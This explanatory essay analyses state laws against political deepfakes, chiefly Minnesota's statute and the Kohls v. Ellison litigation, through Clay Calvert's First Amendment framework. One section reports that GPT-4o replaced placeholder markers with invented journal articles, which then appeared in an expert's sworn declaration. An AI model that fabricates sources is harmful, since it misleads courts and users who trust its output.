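# Clay Calvert on State Laws Against Political Deepfakes: Minnesota, Hawaii and Other States

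## Who Clay Calvert is and the constitutional tests he applies

Clay Calvert is an American legal scholar who writes on the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects freedom of speech from government restriction. He directed the Marion B. Brechner First Amendment Project at the University of Florida, where he is now professor emeritus. Since June 2023 he has been a nonresident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington. His University of Florida faculty profile, *Clay Calvert*, lists more than 150 AEI columns by August 2026 and more than 150 law journal articles, some co-written. He has also filed friend-of-the-court briefs at the Supreme Court, including one in Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association, a 2011 case about violent video games. His articles on fake news date from 2017 and 2018, before any state had a law against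 deepfakes.

Political deepfakes are realistic fake audio, images or video, made with AI or similar tools, that show a candidate or official saying or doing something they never said or did. States began passing laws against them in 2019. Whether such a law survives a court challenge depends heavily on which constitutional test the judge applies, and much of Calvert's writing is about that choice.

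### The steps of the test

Calvert's *Curing the First Amendment Scrutiny Muddle Through a Breyer-Based Blend Up* describes four questions that judges ask before they weigh the interests at stake. They first ask whether the law regulates speech or conduct, and then whether any conduct is expressive, as flag burning is. They next ask whether the speech falls into a category that the Supreme Court leaves mostly unprotected, such as defamation, incitement or obscenity. If it does not, they ask what kind of law the legislature has written.

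A content-based law regulates speech because of its subject or message. Calvert (2023) explains that such a law faces strict scrutiny by default. Marquette University's *History and Tradition in First Amendment Intellectual Property Cases* (2026) gives the test from Reed v. Town of Gilbert, a 2015 case about a town's sign rules. The government must show that its law is narrowly tailored to further a compelling interest and is the least restrictive means of doing so. Few laws pass this test. AEI's *Proportionality and Framing* (2025) reports that Justice Clarence Thomas found only one speech case in which a statute survived after at least five justices thought strict scrutiny applied.

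To see how the steps work, suppose a state makes it a crime, in the sixty days before an election, to share a realistic AI-made video of a candidate saying something they never said. A nurse posts a clip in which the governor appears to promise the state's largest lake to a bottling company. The nurse means it as a joke about a water contract, but some viewers think it's real, and a prosecutor brings charges.

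The nurse's lawyer starts by arguing that the law is content-based, which is easy. The law covers fake videos of candidates and leaves alone fake videos of actors and athletes, and a police officer would have to watch the clip to know whether it broke the law. (A ban on loudspeakers after midnight would be different. It applies whatever the loudspeaker is playing, so a court would give it the milder test called intermediate scrutiny.)

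The state must then name a compelling interest. It will cite honest elections, and a court will probably accept that interest. The federal district judge in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a challenge to a California deepfake law, accepted it but still struck the law down.

Most of the dispute is over the third step, narrow tailoring. Calvert (2026) writes in *Regulating Political Deepfakes* that a law is not narrowly tailored if some alternative would effectively serve the interest while restricting less speech. The nurse's lawyer can suggest that the state publish a correction, pay for fact-checking or teach voters to spot fakes. The lawyer can also suggest a narrower law, one that exempts parody or punishes only people who set out to trick voters about when and where to vote. The state replies that corrections come too late when a fake appears the night before the polls open. That is a fair point about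 that night, but the law covers sixty days, and a judge would probably strike it down.

### False speech, counterspeech and vagueness

The nurse's video has some protection even though it is false. The leading case on false speech is United States v. Alvarez (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had lied in public about holding the Medal of Honor, which Congress had made a crime. Six justices voted to strike the law down. Four of them, in an opinion by Justice Anthony Kennedy, refused to recognize a general exception for false statements and noted that the government could post a list of medal winners online instead. Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan agreed with the result but applied a less strict test, weighing the harm to speech against the purpose of the law. Breyer also gave a warning directly relevant to deepfakes. He wrote that a lie in politics is more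 likely to change what people do, but that prosecuting it is also more dangerous because the prosecution itself may swing an election.

Some false speech can still be punished. Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, and a public official who sues over one must also prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Fraud is the use of a lie to get something of value from the person deceived. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein applied the same rule to AI in an interview for MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025), saying that a deepfake does not lose protection merely because it is false or made with AI, but that a defamatory deepfake is unprotected.

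It is disputed how many political deepfakes are unprotected speech. Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2025) describes a brief in the California litigation which argued that many election deepfakes resemble things the law already punishes, such as impersonating an official, misusing a person's likeness or lying under oath. The judge in *Kohls v. Bonta* held that California's law fit neither the defamation nor the fraud exception. These positions are partly compatible, because a particular deepfake can be defamatory even though a statute against deepfakes also covers much speech that is not.

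Counterspeech means answering false or harmful speech with more speech instead of suppressing it. Calvert traces the doctrine to Whitney v. California (1927) and its line that "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence." Justice Louis Brandeis wrote those words in a separate opinion, and the Court upheld the conviction. He limited the remedy to cases where there is time for it ("if there be time"), and defenders of deepfake laws rely on that condition. Sometimes there is time, as with a manipulated video that made the congresswoman Nancy Pelosi seem drunk. The Washington Post and others debunked it, according to the law review note *Election Integrity and the First Amendment*, but that doesn't show how many of the video's viewers saw the correction.

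Vagueness is a separate defect. A law is too vague if its terms do not tell people what it forbids, or if they leave officials free to enforce it as they please. People who are unsure what a law forbids tend to avoid lawful speech too. X, Elon Musk's social media company, raised this objection to Minnesota's deepfake law, saying that platforms "cannot understand what the statute permits and what it prohibits," according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk’s X lawsuit alleges Minnesota’s ‘deepfake’ ban censors free speech*.

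### Brown and the argument from new technology

All of these rules are older than generative AI, and Calvert relies on *Brown* to argue for keeping them. California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors in 2005, and the Court struck down the ban 7–2. Teaching American History's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* summarizes Justice Antonin Scalia's objection that the state wanted to create a new category of banned speech. Scalia recalled earlier alarms over dime novels, films and comic books, and wrote that the basic principles of free speech "do not vary" when a new medium appears. California had studies linking violent games with aggression, but the Court wanted proof that the games caused it. Calvert co-wrote a 2013 article on this demand for proof of causation.

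In his October 28 column, *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, Calvert (2026) calls Scalia's opinion a "formidable bulwark" against lawmakers and litigants tempted to erode the safeguards for new communications technologies. FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, similarly argues in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* that doctrine does not reset with each technical advance. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) treats the fear of AI as the latest in a long line of panics over new media.

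The obvious reply is that a realistic fake differs in kind from a comic book. A viewer of a good deepfake thinks they are watching the event, whereas a reader of a false pamphlet knows that someone wrote it. Georgia's House of Representatives took this view when it passed a deepfake bill citing "a unique danger" to the state's elections (quoted in Littau, 2026). FIRE also describes, without endorsing, the worry that people may stop trusting genuine recordings as fakes become common. Loewenstein (2024), in the Fordham Law Review, concludes that a proposed federal ban on deepfakes of candidates in political ads would be constitutional because less restrictive alternatives fail to deal with the risk.

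Brown offers some support for the reply. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the result, warned against assuming that "new technology is fundamentally the same as some older thing." *Books, Video Games, and Glitteratae* (2013) sets this passage beside Scalia's. The whole Court came closer to Alito's view in January 2025, when it upheld the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it shut out of the United States. In that opinion, reprinted by Carolina Academic Press, the Court wrote that new technologies with "transformative capabilities" call for caution.

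The reply mostly doesn't defeat Calvert's argument, because the two are about different stages of the case. Brown determines which test a judge uses, but not the result. The test's third step depends on whether fact-checks and labels work, which is a question of fact. If deepfakes get good enough that corrections stop working, a state could win under the rules Calvert wants to keep, though Brown would still require it to prove that corrections don't work.

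So far there is little proof that political deepfakes do harm. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Political Deepfakes and Elections*, fewer than 200 were reported in 2024 and no one was criminally prosecuted, though the tools have improved a lot since then. The most alarming example that year was a robocall in a fake Joe Biden voice, which suggested to New Hampshire Democrats that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in November. A law against lying about voting procedures would cover that call without restricting satire.

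Relying on Brown has a drawback, because if First Amendment principles "do not vary," the restrictions they have always allowed remain valid too. Bloomberg Industry Group's *Supreme Court Traps Itself in Muddy First Amendment Standards* (2025) points out that the Court repeated the "do not vary" principle in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton, a 2025 decision that let Texas require age checks on pornographic websites. Calvert also doesn't think AI should leave every doctrine unchanged. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, published two weeks after the Brown column, Calvert (2026) asks the Court to clarify the law on obscenity and child pornography now that AI can generate virtual abuse images. The two columns are compatible because the Court already allows a good deal of regulation in those areas, but the second makes "must not change" a little less absolute than it sounds.

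### The scholarship and the columns

In *Escaping Doctrinal Lockboxes in First Amendment Jurisprudence*, Calvert (2020) argued against applying strict scrutiny to every content-based law, though his columns alone might suggest that he firmly supports doing so. He looked at laws on revenge pornography and conversion therapy, where lower courts had been finding clever ways around strict scrutiny. He wanted those courts to openly adopt Breyer's approach instead, under which a court asks whether a law's harm to speech is out of proportion to its purpose. He hoped this would give the Supreme Court an occasion to reconsider Reed.

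The *Scrutiny Muddle* article goes further, proposing that whether a law is content-based should no longer determine the level of scrutiny by itself. A court would apply a stricter or more lenient test depending on how seriously the law threatens the values that justify protecting speech, such as democratic self-government and the search for truth. The article also raises the concern that automatic strict scrutiny turns the First Amendment into a "wrecking ball" against ordinary economic and social legislation.

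Calvert's scholarship is clearly more critical of rigid tests than his columns are. His column on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (Calvert, 2025) treats strict scrutiny of content-based laws as well-established doctrine and faults the Court for inventing a "workaround." Its sequel, *Proportionality and Framing*, describes Thomas's majority opinion as sounding "remarkably like" Breyer, and treats the resemblance as ironic rather than welcome. Both the scholarship and the columns criticize courts that bend a rule while claiming to follow it. The remaining difference may be a matter of genre, since columns explain existing law to lawmakers rather than argue for better law, as an article can.

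Chemerinsky (2023) objects that Breyer's balancing method gives too little guidance to legislators and the lawyers who advise them. The choice of method might matter less than expected for political deepfakes. Satire of a governor is close to the First Amendment's central purpose, so a law that punished it would probably face the strictest of Calvert's tests as well. The two methods could differ on the fake Biden robocall, because it does nothing for self-government and a balancing court could say so at the outset.

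### The state laws

The number of state laws subject to these tests has grown quickly. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, 20 states had election deepfake laws at the end of 2024. By June 2026, more than 30 had passed some law on AI-generated media that applies to political advertising, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Federal courts have struck down some of these laws, in California and Hawaii. No federal statute yet regulates political ads that use AI-generated media.

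Disclaimer rules are the most common type. They allow a deepfake in a political ad if a clear label says that AI made it, and Colorado and Washington also require a tag in the file's metadata. Other states, including Maryland and Texas, prohibit realistic impersonations meant to deceive voters. A third group, which includes Montana and Virginia, gives people a property-like right in their own face and voice, so a candidate can sue over a fake much as they would over a stolen trademark. Many statutes combine the first two types by banning deepfakes but exempting those that carry the prescribed notice, which is known as a disclaimer exemption.

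Enforcement varies just as much. In most states the candidate depicted can sue whoever paid for the ad. California let anyone sue, while in Maryland only the state can act. Penalties run from small fines to prison. Most of the laws exempt satire and genuine news reporting. At the end of 2024, two states, including Minnesota, banned deepfakes even when they carried a label.

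## Minnesota's deepfake law and Kohls v. Ellison

Minnesota's statute is among the harshest of these laws. It makes sharing a political deepfake a crime "with or without disclosure," according to WashU Law's *Political Media*, an overview of state rules. The main challenge to it is Kohls v. Ellison, a federal lawsuit that an online satirist and a state legislator filed in September 2024. Two courts have since ruled for the state, but neither has decided whether the law is constitutional.

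In a March 2026 column on Hawaii's deepfake law, Calvert advises lawmakers to tailor such laws narrowly and to protect satire. The column does not mention Minnesota, so any application of this advice to Minnesota's law is an extrapolation, not Calvert's own view.

### What the statute prohibits

The legislature passed the law, section 609.771 of the Minnesota Statutes, in May 2023 and amended it a year later. *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) quotes the original text and describes the changes, which took effect on July 1, 2024.

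Minnesota's law defines a deepfake as a recording or image "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows something a person really said or did. It must also depend substantially on technical means, not on someone's skill at impersonation. The law therefore doesn't cover a comedian's perfect impression of the governor, but it may cover an AI copy of the governor's voice reading the same script.

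Sharing a deepfake, or agreeing to share one, is a crime only if the other elements are present too.

| Element | 2023 text | After the 2024 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | The person knows, or reasonably should know, that the item is a deepfake | The person knows, or acts with reckless disregard |
| Time window | Within 90 days before an election | Extended to the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the period after absentee voting starts |
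| Consent | The person depicted did not consent | Unchanged |
| Purpose | Intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election | Unchanged |
| Criminal penalty | Up to 90 days and $1,000, or up to five years and $10,000 in aggravated cases | Unchanged |
| Loss of office | None | A convicted state or local candidate forfeits the nomination or office and is disqualified from appointment to others |

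A previous conviction within five years or an intent to cause violence can raise the penalty, according to the magazine Reason. The attorney general, a county or city attorney, the person depicted, or a candidate injured by the deepfake can also ask a court for an order against whoever is spreading it.

The 2024 changes mostly made the law tougher, but the new state-of-mind rule helps defendants. Under the 2023 text, someone who carelessly missed the signs of a fake could be guilty. Lawmakers also considered, but did not enact, a wider definition of a deepfake. The Minnesota House of Representatives described the proposal as covering recordings that leave viewers with a "fundamentally and materially different understanding" of the original, which could have included misleading edits of genuine footage.

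The purpose element does little to narrow the statute, since most people who post about a candidate before an election hope to influence the result. FIRE has criticized both the words "injure" and "influence." The statute has no express exception for parody, so a satirist's protection depends almost entirely on the words "so realistic."

### The Harris video, with and without its label

Christopher Kohls posts political videos under the name Mr Reagan. On July 26, 2024, he published one in the style of a campaign ad for Kamala Harris, then vice president and a candidate for president. In it, an AI copy of her voice says, "I was selected because I am the ultimate diversity hire." Kohls titled the YouTube version "Kamala Harris Ad PARODY," and it carried a notice that sounds or visuals had been significantly edited or digitally generated. Elon Musk shared the video on X without saying it was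 a parody or AI-generated. The next day Mary Franson, a Minnesota state representative, reshared Musk's post, also without a label.

A prosecutor could easily argue most of the elements against either Kohls or Franson. The voice came from AI, Harris had not consented, and an attack on a candidate looks like an attempt to influence an election. Kohls made the video and Franson followed his accounts, so neither could easily claim ignorance. The posts went up more than 90 days before the November election but less than four weeks before the Democratic convention, and the amended time window appears to cover that period.

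That leaves realism. Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota held that no reasonable person would take Kohls's post for a real recording, because Kohls had labeled it. Franson's post was a closer call. The state argued that the video was too implausible to fool anyone even without the label. But its own expert had testified that users often can't tell whether deepfakes are real, and Senator Amy Klobuchar and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had treated Musk's post as realistic. Provinzino concluded that the law "arguably" covered what Franson shared. (Franson had also shared a picture of Governor Tim Walz waving so hard that his forearms flew off. The judge was "quite confident" that nobody would believe that one.)

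So sharing the same video could be lawful or criminal, depending on what the person sharing it writes above it. This reading gives a parody label much the same effect as a disclaimer exemption, although the legislature never wrote one. It is less clear whether a plain "made with AI" notice would protect a fake that isn't satire. The reasoning suggests it would, if the notice were prominent enough to keep a reasonable viewer from being fooled.

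Kohls's lawyers dislike this reading, even though it puts their client's videos outside the law. In a petition to the appeals court, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) pointed out that the word "parody" was in the title, not the video. They argued that only the video's realism matters under the statute, which contains no exception for accompanying words. The Southeastern Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative legal group, supported them in a brief arguing that the judges had departed from the statute's text. They have a point about the text, which applies the "so realistic" test to the recording or image itself. But the test also depends on what a reasonable person would believe, and people usually read titles.

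### The case against the law, and the state's answers

In the complaint, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024) called the statute "a sledgehammer disguised as a pair of tweezers." The plaintiffs argue that the law punishes political speech because of its content and is not tailored to the harms the state fears. On appeal, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2025) relied on 281 Care Committee v. Arneson, a 2014 decision by the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal trial judges in Minnesota. That case concerned an earlier Minnesota law that made it a crime to knowingly lie to promote or defeat a ballot question.

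The Eighth Circuit struck that law down in 2014. It called counterspeech the "buffer and elixir" for political falsehoods and found criminal penalties far too broad a tool. It also worried that political opponents would use complaints as weapons shortly before an election. In a later election case, *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, Judge David Stras (2026) explains that under the 2014 decision any regulation of "false political speech" faces strict scrutiny.

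Section 609.771 has the same weaknesses. It carries criminal penalties, and it lets a candidate sue a critic during a campaign. Under Calvert's test of narrow tailoring, the state would have to explain why it could not instead publish corrections, keep a public database of known fakes or teach voters to recognize them. It would also have to explain the length of the ban, because in a year with a convention, a primary and a general election, the time windows together can cover many months.

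The state's main answer is that counterspeech doesn't work well enough against deepfakes. Attorney General Keith Ellison filed two expert declarations supporting this, but Provinzino excluded one because it cited articles that a chatbot had invented. The plaintiffs' 2014 precedent was about false claims in general, and Ellison can argue that viewers doubt a claim more readily than a recording. When deciding whether Franson could sue, Provinzino similarly wrote that a statement nobody would believe on paper may become much more persuasive in a deepfake. The parties also cited fake audio, released days before an election in Slovakia, in which a candidate seemed to admit rigging the vote. A fake released that late leaves little time for corrections, but Minnesota's ban runs for 90 days.

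The state's position on satire is stronger than the law's lack of a parody exception suggests. Calvert bases his second principle on Hustler Magazine v. Falwell, a 1988 case in which the Supreme Court protected a fake liquor ad about the preacher Jerry Falwell and a drunken encounter with his mother. Provinzino defines parody as speech that nobody could reasonably interpret as stating actual facts about a person, a definition that also comes from Hustler, by way of a later case. The state can therefore argue that its law doesn't cover the satire Hustler protects. A legal group helped the state for free on appeal, and States United's *Kohls v. Ellison* describes the law as a ban on "clearly deceptive" deepfakes. But some satire is deadpan and relies on the audience briefly believing it. Satirists who work that way must add a label or risk prosecution, the same choice that the Hawaii law Calvert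 criticizes gave satirists.

The complaint also attacks the statute's "ill-defined phrases" as too vague. The Harris video is probably the best evidence for this claim. If the state's lawyers think no reasonable person could believe the video and a US senator treats it as deceptive, an ordinary user can hardly be sure whether the law covers it. But vagueness looks like the weaker of the two claims. Hard cases do not make a law unconstitutional. In August 2026, Stras rejected a vagueness challenge to words such as "impede" and "interfere" in another Minnesota election law because people of ordinary intelligence can understand them, and the deepfake law's "injure" and "influence" are no harder to understand.

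### Why the state has won so far

Franson and Kohls asked for a preliminary injunction on October 11, 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. Judge Provinzino denied it on January 10, 2025. She ruled that Kohls lacked standing because the law did not cover his videos and so did not injure him. She found that Franson had standing but had waited too long to seek the injunction.

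A preliminary injunction is meant to prevent irreparable harm while a case continues, so a plaintiff must show that such harm is likely, as well as that she is likely to win. In free-speech cases, showing a likelihood of winning is usually enough to show likely harm too. But a long, unexplained delay suggests that the harm is not urgent, and Franson had waited more than sixteen months after the governor signed the bill. She had also voted for it. She said she had not realized how much the law covered until July 2024, when a colleague posted a reminder about it. Provinzino was unconvinced and treated Franson's vote as a separate reason to deny relief, because Franson had partly caused the harm herself. Provinzino also noted that Kohls had sued California over a similar law on the day that state's governor signed it.

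The Eighth Circuit affirmed on February 9, 2026. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) agreed that labeled parodies are not deepfakes under the statute and that Kohls had offered no evidence of posting unlabeled ones. Kohls had also argued that the law would scare other people away from sharing his work and so cost him income. The court found no evidence of that either, and X users had shared the Harris video more than 240,000 times.

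Franson argued on appeal that the court should measure her delay from the 2024 amendments. Colloton replied that these changed only the law's timing and penalties. He overlooked the change to the state-of-mind rule, but that change doesn't help Franson because it made her conviction less likely. The new forfeiture penalty gives her a better argument, since it threatened her seat in a way the 2023 law had not, and she sued within three months of its taking effect. A motion against that penalty alone might have avoided the problem of delay, but Franson wanted the court to block the whole ban.

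These rulings leave open whether the law is constitutional. They concerned Kohls's standing to sue and whether Franson's delay ruled out a preliminary injunction. Provinzino wrote that "a determination on Representative Franson's constitutional claims will eventually be made." Colloton declined to give the "guidance" on the constitutional question that the plaintiffs' lawyer had requested. He left the trial court free to take new evidence on Kohls's standing and to consider a permanent injunction for Franson, for which her delay would not necessarily matter. By appealing and agreeing to pause the case in the trial court, the plaintiffs had given up a year in which, Colloton noted, they could probably have moved toward a final ruling.

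The full Eighth Circuit later refused to rehear the appeal. The trial court is now holding the case for possible coordination with a similar suit by X, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page the lawyers have kept updated.

### Who decides what the statute means

The rulings give satirists less security than they seem to. Federal courts can interpret a state law, but the state's supreme court has the last word on its meaning. If a Minnesota prosecutor charged someone over a labeled parody, the state courts could read "so realistic" as the plaintiffs' lawyers do and look only at the video. That may be unlikely, since the state told the federal courts that the law did not cover Kohls's posts. But the attorney general does not control every county attorney. The county attorney in Franson's county declared that he had no present plans to enforce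 the law against anyone, but Provinzino gave this no weight because he could change his mind.

A federal court can deal with this kind of uncertainty by certifying the question, which means asking the state's highest court to interpret the statute before the federal court rules on its constitutionality. Calvert published an article on the practice, *Certifying Questions in First Amendment Cases*, in the Boston College Law Review in 2019, according to his University of Florida profile. Neither federal court certified a question in Kohls. Doing so before a final judgment would be worthwhile because the answer could change the result. The law would be easier to defend if it didn't ban labeled parody.

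### The suit by X

X filed its own challenge in April 2025. Karnowski (2025) reported in *Elon Musk defends political deepfakes on X in latest free speech battle* that the law professor Alan Rozenshtein expected the law to be struck down. X also argued, as Kohls and Franson could not, that Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act overrides Minnesota's statute. Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

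X's case also went to Provinzino. She put the constitutional claims on hold until the Eighth Circuit ruled in Kohls and let the Section 230 claim go ahead, according to Haynes Boone's *As Deepfakes Proliferate, Legal Protections Struggle to Keep Pace*. On December 2, 2025, she held that X lacked standing to bring the Section 230 claim before anyone had enforced the law against it. FindLaw reported that the free-speech claim was still pending but on hold. X's users post a lot of unlabeled material, so the company avoids the problem that defeated Kohls. The court could still find that X lacks standing if it doubts that Minnesota would ever prosecute a platform for its users' posts.

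### The August 2026 ruling on another election law

Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison, which the Eighth Circuit decided on August 20, 2026, shows how the court is likely to approach section 609.771 once a case gets past standing and delay, although it does not involve AI. Another Minnesota statute, section 211B.075, makes it a crime, within 60 days of an election, to spread information that the speaker knows to be materially false in order to keep someone from voting. The Alliance publicly argues that people convicted of felonies cannot vote until they finish their sentences. A state law lets them vote as soon as they leave prison, but the Alliance thinks the Minnesota constitution forbids this.

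Stras and two colleagues ordered a preliminary injunction protecting the Alliance and its members. They held that false statements about voting are not a category of unprotected speech, that strict scrutiny applied, and that the ban probably failed it when applied to the Alliance. The state knew the name and contact details of every felon under supervision, so it could have told them their rights. The law was also lopsided, since it punished someone for saying that felons can't vote but not for saying that 16-year-olds can. The judges also found that the First Amendment barred court orders under the statute that block speech before it happens. They did not strike down the whole statute, and they left its provisions on intimidation and interference to the trial court.

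Much of this would hurt Minnesota in a deepfake case. Section 609.771 also lets courts silence a speaker just before an election, after which the speech no longer matters. Anoka County had argued for the milder test in Justice Breyer's Alvarez opinion, which Calvert favors in his scholarly articles. Stras answered that strict scrutiny would apply to false political speech even under Breyer's approach, so the difference between Calvert's articles and his columns would probably not affect the outcome in this circuit.

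The finding on counterspeech applies less well to deepfakes, because Minnesota has a list of felons under supervision but not of people who watched a fake video. A judge who thinks corrections will not reach those viewers could distinguish the Alliance's case on that ground.

The ruling also makes a narrower law against lies about voting procedures harder to defend. Section 211B.075 is roughly that kind of law, and the Eighth Circuit has now held that it faces strict scrutiny too. The state would have a better case against something like the fake Biden robocall, though, because that message was not an arguable reading of any law.

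## The expert declaration with citations invented by AI

Minnesota used expert witnesses to try to answer the factual question of whether corrections reach and persuade people who have watched a fake. On November 1, 2024, Attorney General Ellison filed declarations from two professors with his brief opposing the injunction. Jevin West directs a University of Washington center that studies misinformation, and Jeff Hancock, a communication professor at Stanford, directs Stanford's Social Media Lab. Hancock's declaration cited two articles that do not exist. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model he used through ChatGPT, had made them up.

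To meet the narrow-tailoring test that Calvert applies, Ellison needed to show that counterspeech doesn't work well enough. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison's Motion* (2024), he cited Hancock to show that "counterspeech is insufficient to combat the unique harms that deepfakes inflict."

### The two articles and how they got there

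The declaration had 12 pages and 15 citations, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert accused of using AI to fabricate court statement* (2024). Hancock charged the state $600 an hour and signed the declaration under penalty of perjury.

In one passage Hancock wrote that people may struggle to tell real from manipulated content even after learning that deepfakes exist. He cited a 2023 article by Hwang, Zhang and Wang in the Journal of Information Technology & Politics. The journal is real, but the plaintiffs' lawyers found unrelated articles on the cited pages. The citation's DOI, a permanent link to a publication, led to an error message, and searches on Google, Bing and Google Scholar did not find the article. On November 15 the lawyers asked Judge Provinzino to exclude the declaration.

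The law professor Eugene Volokh then checked the other references. In *Apparent AI Hallucinations in AI Misinformation Expert's Court Filing Supporting Anti-AI-Misinformation Law*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he reported that a second article, "Deepfakes and the Illusion of Authenticity," also could not be found. Hancock had cited it for the claim that people believe deepfake videos more readily than written misinformation because video engages several senses at once. A third citation named the wrong authors for a real article.

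Hancock admitted all three errors on November 27. As the law firm Dechert (2024) summarizes his explanation, he had written bullet points, typing "[cite]" as a reminder to himself where a point needed a source, and asked GPT-4o to turn them into a short paragraph. The model replaced the reminders with invented references, and Hancock pasted the result into his document without noticing them. The mistake is easy to understand, since a language model produces likely text and an academic claim is usually followed by a reference. But Hancock studies this technology professionally, and he had said in 2023 that such models can "make stuff up."

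Hancock stood by every substantive point, and Ellison asked permission to file a corrected version with real sources. The plaintiffs' lawyers objected that the new sources didn't support the old claims. For the claim about video and text, Hancock now cited an editorial of his own. In it, he reported that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video, and only speculated that deepfakes might have a greater impact.

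This objection hurts the state's case more than the invented reference does, because it concerns the best source Hancock could find when he knew that everyone would check. Still, the editorial doesn't refute him. Noticing that a speaker is lying is different from noticing that the speaker is a fake, and people could be equally bad at spotting lies in every medium but find fakes especially hard to spot.

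### Why the judge excluded the declaration

On January 10, 2025, Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota issued the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude*. Federal judges normally admit expert evidence only if it is relevant and reliable, as required by Rule 702 and Daubert, a 1993 Supreme Court case. Because evidence at the preliminary-injunction stage is less formal, she considered each expert's competence, personal knowledge and credibility instead of carrying out the full analysis.

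Provinzino wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court." She found Hancock's explanation plausible, did not think he had meant to deceive anyone, and did not object to his using AI for research. But he normally checks the references in his academic articles with software, and it troubled her that he had not done so for a statement made under penalty of perjury. That penalty is supposed to make witnesses careful, and courts rely on it when they accept a witness's word. Other courts had already punished lawyers for citing invented cases, and she saw no reason to treat an expert more gently.

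She refused the corrected version as moot because she had decided not to consider Hancock's testimony at all. She therefore did not need to decide whether Ellison had a good excuse for filing late.

Ellison's lawyers said they had not known the citations were fake, and Provinzino believed them. But she reminded them that federal rules make lawyers personally responsible for checking what they file. She suggested lawyers may now have to ask witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified the output. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026), a column about attorneys who cite AI-generated fakes, similarly demands "personal, buck-stops-here accountability" from any attorney who delegates work to generative AI.

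Provinzino still denied the plaintiffs a preliminary injunction the same day, without reaching the constitutional question that the experts addressed. In a footnote to that order, she called them "largely irrelevant" to the outcome. A flawless declaration from Hancock would not have changed the result, nor would excluding West's. Hancock's declaration is excluded only for the preliminary-injunction motion, so Minnesota can present new evidence on counterspeech if the case reaches a final ruling.

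### Whether catching the fakes shows that counterspeech works

The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote that by exposing the fake articles they had "demonstrated the continuing vitality of counterspeech against AI fakery." They have a point. Hancock and the attorney general's office both missed the fakes, but the lawyers found at least one within two weeks, and a law professor with a blog found the second a few days later. In an election, a candidate shown in a deepfake has at least as much reason to expose it as these lawyers had to expose the fake articles.

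The two cases differ after the fake is exposed, however. Provinzino had to read both sides before she ruled, while a voter who sees a fake may never see the correction. The fake articles were also unusually easy to disprove, because anyone can look up the journal and page numbers in a citation. With a recording of a supposedly private conversation, there is nothing to look up. The candidate can only deny that it is real, and a guilty candidate would also deny a real recording.

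The timing is awkward for the plaintiffs as well. Hancock's declaration went in four days before the 2024 presidential election, and their motion came ten days after it. As a response to a deepfake of a candidate, that would have been useless. (They were working to a court deadline and may have spotted the problem sooner.)

The plaintiffs asked Provinzino to exclude the declaration, and she did. Counterspeech would have meant pointing out the fake articles and leaving her to discount it. Courts can exclude such material because they have rules about evidence that nobody would accept for political debate. The episode is therefore decent evidence that motivated opponents detect fakes, but very weak evidence about what happens to an audience afterwards.

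An adversary's correction can also be misleading. The plaintiffs argued that West's declaration contradicted his 2020 book on misinformation, and quoted the book's statement that regulation conflicts with the First Amendment. Provinzino found that they had left out the end of the paragraph, where West and his co-author wrote that the need for an informed public "could justify governmental regulation of social media." She had the book in front of her, but most people who read a fact-check don't have the original.

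The lawyers drew a second lesson from the affair, which I think is better than the first.

Ellison was asking the court to accept a declaration with invented sources because its substance was true, while defending a law that threatens ordinary people with prison for sharing fakes. The lawyers argued that officials who decide which falsehoods matter will be lenient toward their own. This objection holds even if corrections never work. But Ellison's conduct only weakly supports it, because he admitted the errors and told the court he would not oppose excluding the original declaration if the court refused the corrected one.

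### The evidence that remains

Hancock's claims about deepfakes might be accurate despite his carelessness, as Provinzino allowed, but the state is left relying on West, whose declaration she admitted. West described deepfakes as cheap to make, quick to spread and hard for an average person to detect. He also gave examples from abroad, including a video, released on the day of a Taiwanese election, in which a candidate appeared to endorse a rival.

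Ellison built his argument about counterspeech on this testimony. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Exclude* (2024) quotes his argument that a correction is unlikely to reach everyone a deepfake has influenced and cannot help the viewers it doesn't reach. The plaintiffs answered that no correction of any kind of speech ever reaches everyone who heard the lie, and that the government could have won *Alvarez* if it only had to show that much.

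They are right that the state's standard is too easy to meet. But Minnesota can still make a narrower argument that corrections reach so few viewers, or persuade them so poorly, that most of the damage remains. It can try to prove this because Provinzino treated the effectiveness of counterspeech as a fact on which experts may testify. West's declaration probably isn't enough. Provinzino admitted it as general education about AI and deepfakes, and the plaintiffs complained that West used no method to support its conclusion on counterspeech.

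Minnesota has lost a case on weak evidence before. In 2006, a federal judge permanently blocked the state's law on violent video games. The judge found that the research article the state had submitted to defend the law did not support its case because of flaws acknowledged in the article itself.

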